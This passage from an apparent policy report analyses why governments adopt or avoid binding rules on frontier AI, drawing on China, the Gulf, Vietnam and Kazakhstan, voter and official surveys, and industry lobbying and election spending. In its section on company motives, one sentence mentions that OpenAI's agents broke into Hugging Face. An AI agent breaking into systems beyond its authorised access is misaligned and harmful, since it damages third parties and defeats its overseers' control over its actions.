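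China trails the United States in AI, which strengthens the case for growth. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models. A government in that position might delay limits on training even if its supporters earned nothing from the industry, so the delay is weak evidence that AI companies have captured the party.

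Coalition size is also hard to apply to these states. China's Communist Party has about 100 million members and its Central Committee about 200 full members, but nobody outside knows how many of these people's support Xi needs. Individual ministers seem easy to replace. On 6 November the legislature removed the industry minister, and Xinhua gave no reason. In the model, a leader whose supporters are this easy to replace can impose a rule they dislike, so China's lack of a training rule probably reflects what the leadership wants more than what its supporters would tolerate.

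The wider public still has some influence, because unrest can threaten the party. Sacks cites Wuhan, where taxi drivers' protests against Baidu's driverless cars drew the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have since ruled for workers who lost their jobs to AI. This fits the later version of selectorate theory, in which a leader who fears revolt provides more for people outside the coalition. Such pressure favours rules on how AI is used rather than how it is trained, because losing a job gives people an immediate reason to protest and the risk from a future training run does not.

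### Why AI can be a private good for rulers

AI can also help a government prevent protest, which makes it more valuable to the ruling coalition than most industries are. Facial recognition cameras let the police find organisers before a crowd forms. The cameras may also replace some of the officers whose loyalty the ruler would otherwise have to buy, and favoured firms can be given the contracts to supply them. A ruler who benefits in these ways would lose more from a rule that slowed the whole industry than one would estimate from the companies' profits alone.

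The best evidence that this happens comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023). The paper combines nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 episodes of unrest, drawn from a database of news reports. The combined data show when local police forces bought facial recognition, which companies they bought it from, and what unrest had occurred in the area beforehand.

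Purchases rose in the quarter after local unrest, but a growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. To test whether unrest was the cause, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but has no obvious effect on the police budget. Unrest predicted from the weather was also followed by more purchases.

The study also used weather to test whether facial recognition deters protest. Good protest weather produced less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of the technology, as would be expected if it worked. This evidence is more indirect than the evidence on purchases. Areas that bought more cameras may also have hired more police or censored more posts, and reporters may have found it harder to cover protests there, although the study tried to account for several such differences.

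Facial recognition companies also benefited from government contracts. In the two years after their first contract, they produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for commercial customers. They also became more likely to export, possibly because police contracts gave them access to large amounts of video that they could use to improve other products.

So political control and innovation can support each other, at least in facial recognition. But the study does not measure regulation, and facial recognition systems are much smaller and more specialised than frontier models. A general-purpose model may be less clearly useful to an autocrat. It can sort through reports from informers or draft propaganda, but it can also give citizens information that the government censors. This might explain why the Chinese government both encourages AI companies and closely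 inspects their products.

### Owners and importers: the Gulf, Vietnam and Kazakhstan

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the state owns much of the AI industry. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, the leading Emirati company. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called Humain in 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. Aramco, the state oil company, is the Saudi developer on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

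Neither country appears to have a statute that binds developers of frontier models. Both have issued principles on AI ethics, and both have general laws on data protection and online content that also apply to AI. They are at about step 1 on the bindingness scale.

Selectorate theory offers a simple reason why some of these governments might resist binding rules on AI training. Where the ruling family or its funds own the developers, the rents from AI go directly to the winning coalition, so rules that reduce those rents would impose a large loss per coalition member (L/W). These rulers also have less need of a statute, since an owner can stop a training run without one. But they would use that power to protect their own interests, so it gives people outside the coalition no assurance that anyone has tested the model.

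Some of the firmest legal constraints on Gulf developers come from abroad. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Chatham House, a British research institute, observes that middle powers no longer want strict governance because they worry about access to frontier technology. In the Gulf, that worry seems to have led to foreign conditions on chips but no domestic rules on the models trained on them.

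Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed AI laws without having a frontier industry. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted its law in December 2025, and most of it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties, such as conformity assessment, documentation and human oversight, on high-risk systems. Kazakhstan's law, signed in November 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans uses such as social scoring and manipulative systems and requires labels on synthetic content.

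| Country | Who owns the main developers | AI statute | Separate duties for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Mostly private firms, some with state investment | No comprehensive law | None on training |
| United Arab Emirates | State bodies and firms tied to the ruling family | None found | None found |
| Saudi Arabia | State funds and companies | None found | None found |
| Vietnam | Private and state firms, none at the frontier | In force since March 2026 | None apparent |
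| Kazakhstan | Few developers | In force since January 2026 | None apparent |

Neither law seems to contain a compute threshold or separate duties for the largest models. A foreign frontier model could fall under them as part of a high-risk product, such as a medical tool, but its developer would not have to report a training run. Both laws resemble the EU's rules on high-risk uses more than its rules on general-purpose models.

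These two cases match the formula's prediction for a country with no frontier industry. They only weakly confirm it, because the laws barely regulate frontier training and both governments also present them as ways to attract investment and promote the industry. Vietnam is the more useful comparison because it is a one-party state like China. It has the comprehensive statute that China has been preparing since 2023, so the form of government alone does not determine policy. Vietnam probably moved first in part because it had less of its own industry to worry about.

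### Speed without commitment

Supporters of strong central government often argue that autocracies can regulate new technology faster because no opposition party, court or filibuster stands in the way. China's 2023 measures support this argument. The CAC published a draft in April, and the rules were in force by August. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In October 2026, China announced an export registration requirement and imposed it the same day.

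But all of these Chinese rules came from ministries, and democracies can also act fast by executive order. In June 2026, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from an Anthropic model without a new law. China has taken longer than South Korea to write a comprehensive statute, which requires ministries to settle their differences. Rules made by ministries or executive order are also easier to reverse than statutes.

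It is harder to tell whether an autocracy will enforce a rule against companies it wants to succeed. China's leaders can hurt a large company. In 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments firm, days before what would have been the largest in history. The next year they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its domestic revenue for 2019, a higher percentage than the EU can fine a model developer. More recently, regulators made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, as ChinaTalk recounts.

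The pressure on technology companies eased after 2022, when economic growth slowed. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes this cycle, in which regulators leave an industry alone while the leadership wants growth, crack down hard when its priorities change, and retreat when the damage becomes clear. A company deciding whether to comply has to guess which phase comes next. Suppose compliance costs 10, the penalty is 30, and the company sees a one-in-four chance of enforcement. The expected penalty is 7.5, which is less than the cost of complying, so the company will evade the rule. If enforcement were certain, a penalty of 15 would be enough to make it comply.

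*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, would pause the most powerful AI for 20 years and rely on national regulators that are independent of politics. A 2025 forum post objects that Chinese regulators cannot be independent in this sense, because they follow party priorities and tend to enforce AI rules selectively, in campaigns. Local governments can also undermine enforcement. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect local factories, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city proud of its AI company might similarly help it get through an inspection.

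The post's comparison between air pollution and frontier training is reasonable, but it is one writer's argument by analogy and gives no case of a Chinese AI company hiding a training run. Frontier training would also be easier to inspect than air pollution in one respect, because a central inspector would have a small number of companies and very large data centres to watch, while Hebei had thousands of factories.

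So far, China has enforced its AI rules where the leadership's priorities are clear. Mills, a secondary source, reports that the CAC penalised the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Both apps belong to ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies, so its size did not protect it. But correcting labels is a small burden for ByteDance. Whether the state would stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from training a model it considered important to national power is untested, because no rule yet requires it to do so.

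State support makes that test harder to pass. Chatham House calls China's AI labs "state-directed", which goes too far for firms such as Moonshot that compete with one another and make many of their own decisions. But Caixin reported in October that a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had begun investing in companies, and a state that shares in an industry's profits has a reason to overlook its violations. The problem may be worse in Vietnam, where the defence ministry owns Viettel, one of the country's largest technology companies. It is hard to imagine a civilian regulator fining Viettel without the ministry's consent.

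Outside inspection could substitute for an independent regulator. The forum post points out that China already accepts international inspectors at civil nuclear sites, where the national regulators also sit within party-led ministries. Chatham House, however, expects China to refuse any agreement that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes. The two views are compatible if inspectors can verify how much computing a data centre has used without seeing the model.

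## Surveys of voters and officials: what people want and how much it matters to them

Surveys ask people directly what they want, so researchers don't have to infer the wishes of a government's supporters from what the government does, which would be circular. They show broad support for regulating AI, even in countries without a binding rule on frontier developers, but provide much weaker evidence that the issue decides anyone's vote.

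### An experiment in seven countries

In the widest recent comparison, published in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.3, and country averages ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China.

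The main part of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package was a hypothetical proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

- Objective: to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Authority: government authorities or technology firms write the rules.
- Level: the rules are national or international.

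A respondent might have to choose between a national safety rule written by the government and an international innovation rule written by companies. Any of the three differences could explain that one choice. But each respondent judged nine pairs, which gave the researchers 256,302 proposals to compare. Because a computer assigned the features at random, proposals aimed at safety had on average the same mix of other features as those aimed at innovation. So if people chose the safety proposals more often, the objective must be the reason.

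Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal when its objective was safety. Giving authority to government rather than companies raised that likelihood by only 3 points, as did making the rules international rather than national. The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over a different objective, because both proposals had the same objective in three of every seven pairs. When the objectives differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

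The table gives the gaps for each country in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred companies to government, or national rules to international ones. An asterisk marks a gap too small to distinguish from zero at the usual 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
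| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The Chinese preference for safety has a p-value of 0.072, meaning that if people in China had no preference, about 7% of such surveys would still show a gap at least that large. Without the weights that make the sample resemble the population, both the Chinese and the Indian preferences for safety become statistically significant. Any preference in China is small, though, since the safety proposal would win a direct contest there by about 51% to 49%.

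Public opinion does not match the rules in these countries. British respondents preferred safety most strongly, but Britain has no binding rule on frontier models. Chinese respondents had the weakest preference, but their government can block a chatbot's public release. Germans and Britons gave nearly the same answers, so public opinion can hardly explain why the EU has a strict law and Britain doesn't. American respondents would choose an international, government-written rule for safety about 60% of the time, and a national, company-written rule for innovation only about 40% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the second rule close to current US policy.

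### Ideology, trust and social position

Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted whether people wanted AI regulated. On the seven-point scale, left-wing respondents scored 0.09 higher than centrists and right-wing respondents 0.04 lower, and neither difference was significant. People who saw AI as high risk scored 0.63 higher than those who saw it as low risk. But people with more trust in their government more often wanted it, rather than companies, to write the rules.

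This bears on the idea that party coalitions explain AI policy. If right-wing voters want regulation about as much as left-wing voters do, a right-wing government that refuses it is probably responding to something other than its voters' ideology, perhaps donors, companies or its leader's own views. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so supporters of particular parties could still differ in how much regulation they want.

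Social position mattered more. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller, but their preference for government over companies was 8.6 points larger. In the full sample, people with more education and income were also more likely to want AI regulated at all.

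The researchers had not planned the elite comparison in advance, and the mix of countries may explain part of the result. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% of the American, British and German samples. Suppose social position made no difference, and everyone in India and China preferred safety by 2.2 points and everyone elsewhere by 16.7, the averages from the table. If, hypothetically, 60% of the elite but only 15% of the others came from India and China, the elite would still appear to prefer safety by 8 points and the others by 14.5, a gap of 6.5 points.

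Even a real difference between social classes would not tell us what a winning coalition wants, because many well-paid professionals do not belong to one. A San Francisco surgeon who always votes Democratic counts as elite in the survey but is not part of a Republican president's coalition, while a retired factory worker in a closely contested state might be. In China, the people whose support Xi Jinping needs are too few and too powerful to appear in an online survey panel. A high income also does not mean that someone shares in the profits of AI companies, which was why coalition members opposed a rule in the selectorate example.

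The experiment has other limits. Its scenarios concerned AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and none mentioned training frontier models. The preference for safety was similar in all three settings, at 12 to 14 points, so it might well extend to frontier training. The preference for government authority is less likely to, because it disappeared in the workplace questions. Respondents also could not reject both proposals, and nobody told them what either would cost.

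The Chinese answers call for extra caution because researchers using indirect questions have found that people in China overstate their support for the government when asked directly. This could inflate the 10.5-point preference for government authority. It should affect the choice between safety and innovation less, because official policy endorses both.

### American polls on testing, bans and superintelligence

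American pollsters have asked about measures closer to binding rules on frontier training. The most detailed results come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. The institute favours public oversight of AI, and its *New Polling* page describes a sister organisation that builds support for AI policies. The survey's questions, paraphrased in the table, covered four of the main ideas for regulating frontier AI.

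| Measure | Alternative | For the measure | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | Oppose it | 71% | 13% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs | A light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
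| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | Disagree | 82% | 8% |

Support for the temporary ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Most Americans seem to want some kind of rule and will accept a pause if nothing else is on offer, so the 63% figure alone probably overstates how many want a pause. Support for banning a local data centre likewise fell from 57% when the alternative was a centre with no AI rules to 38% when the centre came with safeguards. The institute appears to have compared separate questions instead of assigning wordings at random, so earlier questions could have influenced later answers.

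The 82% for controlling superintelligence probably overstates support for a law. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and few would argue for building a machine that nobody can control. The same applies to the 86% who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, since the question did not specify what kind of switch or who would operate it. The item on drug-style review is the closest to licensing, but it concerns approval of a model and leaves open whether the developer would need permission before training.

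Majorities in two polls with different methods leaned toward stricter AI regulation. In May 2026, Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters drawn at random from a national voter file. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a random sample of 1,320 adults. Asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, 68% answered too little and 8% too much (*Artificial Intelligence* topline report, 2026).

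The federal preemption that the White House wants has little support. Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states act until Congress does and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating. When Annenberg asked in February and March which level of government should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. The two results are consistent if people want a federal law but don't want to go without rules until it passes. However, a third of Annenberg's respondents were not sure who should lead, so many people may not have a settled opinion.

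### What happens when a question brings in a party or China

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers when the AI Policy Institute asked about measures in the abstract, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferring mandatory standards to no regulation. The gap was wider in the Annenberg survey, where 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. This may be partly because Annenberg asked people to judge a government run by Republicans. Some Republicans who want safety standards may be reluctant to criticise Trump for not providing them.

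A poll that named the administration is consistent with this. The Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) found that in December 2025, 36% of registered voters trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount "to regulate AI in a way that protects the public", while 55% trusted it not a lot or not at all. The project campaigns against large technology companies, but the more important limit is that everyone got the same question, so the poll can't show how much Trump's name matters. An experiment could measure this by describing one bill to everyone, telling a random half that Trump supports it, and comparing support between the two halves.

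The argument about competition with China needs the same kind of test. Opponents of binding rules often warn that such rules would let China overtake the United States, and a voter who believes this will expect a rule to do more harm to economic growth. In the Annenberg survey from February and March, 43% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China, 5% expected a positive effect, and 30% were not sure. Those figures do not show whether a warning about China would make people give up a rule they otherwise want.

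Security language does not seem to increase Republican support for AI testing. When the AI Policy Institute described federal testing as a national-security measure, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it, whereas 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. Support for the security version was lower by 7 points among Republicans and 16 among Democrats, though the two questions may have differed in more than the mention of security.

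International rules divide the parties more than domestic ones do. A Fox News poll found voters split between coordinating AI regulation with other countries (51%) and acting independently (49%). About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, while about six in ten Republicans wanted independence. A treaty on frontier training would therefore start with much less Republican support than a domestic testing rule.

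### Support is not the same as salience

Support is how many people favour a policy, and salience is how much weight they give it when choosing whom to vote for. A politician can safely ignore a policy with 80% support if hardly anyone bases their vote on it.

In the Fox News poll, 80% put protecting the public ahead of innovation, but only 40% called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent, with another 37% calling it very urgent. Even these urgency figures probably overstate how much the issue matters to voters, because Fox News asked about AI alone. Someone can call AI, inflation, crime and health care all extremely urgent and then vote based on inflation. A better question would make respondents rank the issues or choose between candidates who differ on several of them. Exit polls come closer to measuring what decides votes, because they question people who have just voted.

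Suppose 80 voters in 100 favour a rule and 20 oppose it, and 2% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents would change their vote over it. A government that passes the rule gains 1.6 votes and loses 3, so it does better by refusing, even though the public backs the rule four to one. It would break even if 3.75% of the supporters would change their vote. A small rise in salience among supporters can therefore change a government's decision even if support stays the same.

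Voters may give AI low priority partly because they don't trust either party to handle it. An NBC News poll in early 2026 found that 57% of registered voters thought AI's downsides outweighed its benefits, but that voters trusted neither party to deal with the problems (The Washington Times, 2026). Someone who cares about AI but sees no difference between the parties has little reason to vote on it. People also seem to connect AI with more familiar worries. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and reports that 79% worry the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces. A candidate could respond to that worry with a jobs programme without mentioning frontier training.

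Voters may care more about data centres than about AI models. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to new data centres "in your area" rose from 49% to 61% between the early spring and the summer of 2026. Over the same months, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Most respondents took part both times, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the difference. People notice a data centre's effect on their electricity bills and the view from their homes, but they don't notice training runs. Even without rules on models, local opposition could limit frontier training by making it harder to build the clusters.

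Salience can also change suddenly. Contributors to The Argument, an online magazine, compared AI with abortion. Overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular before the Supreme Court did it, but polls at the time gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans. The contributors expect that a crisis could make AI matter to voters just as suddenly.

### What officials and parliaments want

Officials may see AI differently from voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

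| Agree that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The gap between the parties halved in a year, from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events that year, but the change shows that elected Republicans had no fixed objection to regulating AI. Many Republican state legislators have also opposed federal preemption, which is consistent with this.

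These local officials do not set the rules for frontier developers. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so supporting regulation had few consequences for them. About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make such decisions, while 30% felt informed enough. Officials who feel poorly informed may rely on whoever offers them expertise, including the developers.

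The best evidence of what national legislators want is what they discuss. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms, then used a language model to identify the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and record what each speaker proposed. The model's relevance labels matched a human coder's for 97.8% of the 538 speeches in a test set.

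The parliaments spent little time on AI. The share of speeches that mentioned it rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and about a third of those speeches concerned work. Most of the proposals speakers made (55.2%) were for investment and support for adoption, while 21.8% were for regulation and restriction, 20.6% for training workers, and 2.3% for compensating people who lose out.

Unlike the respondents in the seven-country survey, the parties divided by ideology. Only the radical left put regulation first. Greens split evenly between regulation and adoption, social democrats leaned towards adoption, and liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right clearly favoured adoption. The radical right's position is surprising, because earlier research found that workers threatened by automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Speakers from these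 parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity for the nation.

There may therefore be a gap between voters and parliaments. In the workplace part of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the public preferred safety to innovation by 12 points, and six of their seven countries are among the 33 whose parliaments Chueri and Törnberg studied. But the two studies measured different things, because the experiment forced people to choose, while a speaker in parliament can support both investment and safety rules. Chueri and Törnberg say their evidence cannot establish a gap in representation. Their category of regulation also has little to do with dangerous models, since its largest part (36%) concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media.

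Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and favour its adoption, even after the researchers controlled for ideology, country and year. This is consistent with Labour's change of course in Britain after the 2024 election, though it does not prove that taking office changes a party's position.

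## Lobbying and campaign money: what industry pressure has achieved

A government considering a binding rule hears from the companies that would have to follow it as well as from voters. Public records show how much AI companies spend on lobbying and elections, but not what effect the spending has. The 2026 US midterms are the largest test so far of whether industry money can determine who writes the rules. The companies disagree about what they want, and groups backed by rival developers and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on those elections, some of it against each other.

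### What the lobbying registers show

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Frontier developers account for a small but growing share of that total. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). Older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress (Fortune, 2026).

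Totals based on the same official filings can differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to Nvidia using a different accounting method. That would make Nvidia's spending hard to compare with the other two companies' spending, but it wouldn't change the sum of the three filings. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately, which could count some of the money twice.

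The 23 technology companies and associations with the largest lobbying budgets in Brussels declare a combined €73 million a year, more than any other sector, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). That is 58% more than in 2020. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports a total of €151 million for the whole digital industry in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. Technology companies lobbied on AI more than on any other subject in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

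These European figures are less reliable than they look. Campaign groups that want tighter limits on lobbying compiled them from companies' self-declared budgets, and too few officials check the entries. LobbyControl left out at least 16 of the 189 largest declared budgets because they seemed implausibly high, and it suspects other companies of declaring too little.

### Why spending does not measure influence

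Companies lobby hardest against bills they think will pass, so heavy spending can accompany strict rules. Suppose lobbying cuts any bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points, and companies fight bills that would otherwise have a 60% chance but ignore those with a 20% chance. The bills they fight would then pass 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, so a researcher comparing the two groups would wrongly conclude that lobbying helps bills pass.

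The filings also don't show whether a company supported or opposed a particular provision, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). They list only subjects. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's topics included copyright, safety oversight and cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

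Much industry influence never appears in lobbying registers. Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials focus on. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The interviews, held before most of today's rules existed, show which channels experts noticed but not how often those channels changed a law.

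A more direct method is to compare companies' requests with the resulting legal text. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026), the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory did this "article by article" for the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025. They found that the proposal closely followed industry demands. Industry also had far better access, with companies making up 114 of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops on the package, compared with nine civil society organisations.

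The match may reflect lobbying, but the Commission may have wanted the same changes anyway. Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness had already named the AI Act as a target for deregulation. The industry also didn't get everything it wanted. Meta sought a "complete overhaul" of the EU's digital laws and a pause in applying new ones, but the Omnibus that became law in July 2026 left the AI Act's duties on frontier models in place.

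Companies can also put pressure on the EU through the US government. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said the company would seek Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it. If the US government then threatens tariffs, that pressure does not appear in the EU register, although it may matter more than all the declared meetings.

### What the companies want

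The largest developers and their investors now disagree openly about binding rules.

| Company or investor | What it has asked for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | State transparency laws in 2025, then mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases |
| OpenAI | Regulatory relief in return for cooperating with the government in 2025, then mandatory national rules |
| Google | A national framework in place of differing state rules |
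| Meta | An overhaul of EU digital law, and AI-friendly officials in US states |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Light national rules that override state laws |

Anthropic's position changed most clearly in June 2026, when Amodei published the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed that independent assessors test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw one already in use. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) calls this a marked departure from the industry's earlier preference for disclosure. Adopting his proposal would put a country at step 4 on the bindingness scale.

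OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants light regulation. The two positions may be compatible, because a mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws could satisfy both.

Google told the White House in 2025 that it wanted a single federal approach to frontier models. Meta has put more effort into elections, setting aside $65 million to help AI-friendly candidates for state office, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies, pay for much of Leading the Future. The industry commonly argues for a single rulebook on the grounds that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (The Next Web, 2026).

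Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, has backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. But both groups accept some rules and want to protect children online, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. They disagree mainly over preemption. Public First would let states keep their own safeguards unless Congress adopts adequate ones, which makes it a difficult opponent for companies that want a single weak standard.

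### Sincere concern or an advantage over rivals

A company that asks for regulation may believe its technology is dangerous, or it may hope the rule will hurt competitors more than itself. A $10 million audit would take 2% of annual revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.02% from one that brings in $50 billion. Large developers could therefore use mandatory audits to hold back small ones.

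The state laws that Anthropic supported don't fit well with the idea that it wanted to burden small competitors, because their $500 million revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties.

But Anthropic's main competitors are large, and a testing rule would cost more for those with weaker safety programmes. Amodei's essay also proposed that democracies share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, which would hurt Chinese developers however carefully they tested their models. Amodei may sincerely think such controls make the world safer, but they would also help his company.

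Anthropic's support for a power to block releases is harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, so assessors would test its products early and might block one. A company that wanted only an advantage would probably ask for a test it was sure to pass. Anthropic may be confident of passing, or may prefer published tests to the kind of improvised order that forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June.

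OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, because its call for rules came two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident may have persuaded its executives that voluntary precautions were not enough. They may also have decided that regulation was coming and that supporting it would give them more say in the rules.

If legislators proposed a rule that cost a company more than its rivals, the company's response would help show which of the two readings is right, because a company worried mainly about safety might still accept it. Anthropic's record is mixed. It was less supportive of SB 1047 than of the milder SB 53, but by 2026 it was asking for more than SB 1047 would have required.

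### Two networks in the midterms

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish its opponents. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

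Public First started a few months later to oppose it. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a related nonprofit in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". The company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though a large donation for educating the public can free up other money for campaigns.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
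|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |

These figures come from a report carried by NDTV Profit while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. That network backed many candidates who were almost certain to win, so its much higher win rate doesn't show that it had more influence. Suppose that money changed no result, and that a group's candidates win 98% of the time in safe seats and half the time in close ones. A group that backed 36 candidates in safe seats and 12 in close ones would expect to win about 41 of the 48, while one that backed 3 in safe seats and 14 in close ones would expect to win about 10 of the 17. These totals match the two groups' records, though the win rates and the splits between safe and close seats are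 invented.

The spending records support this explanation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, much of it on competitive races. Leading the Future then put most of its general election money into safe seats.

Win rates also depend on whether one counts seats or dollars. White tracked crypto and AI money together in *Election results* and found that outside groups got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%). But only 72% of the money went to the winning side, because the groups spent more on average in the races they lost.

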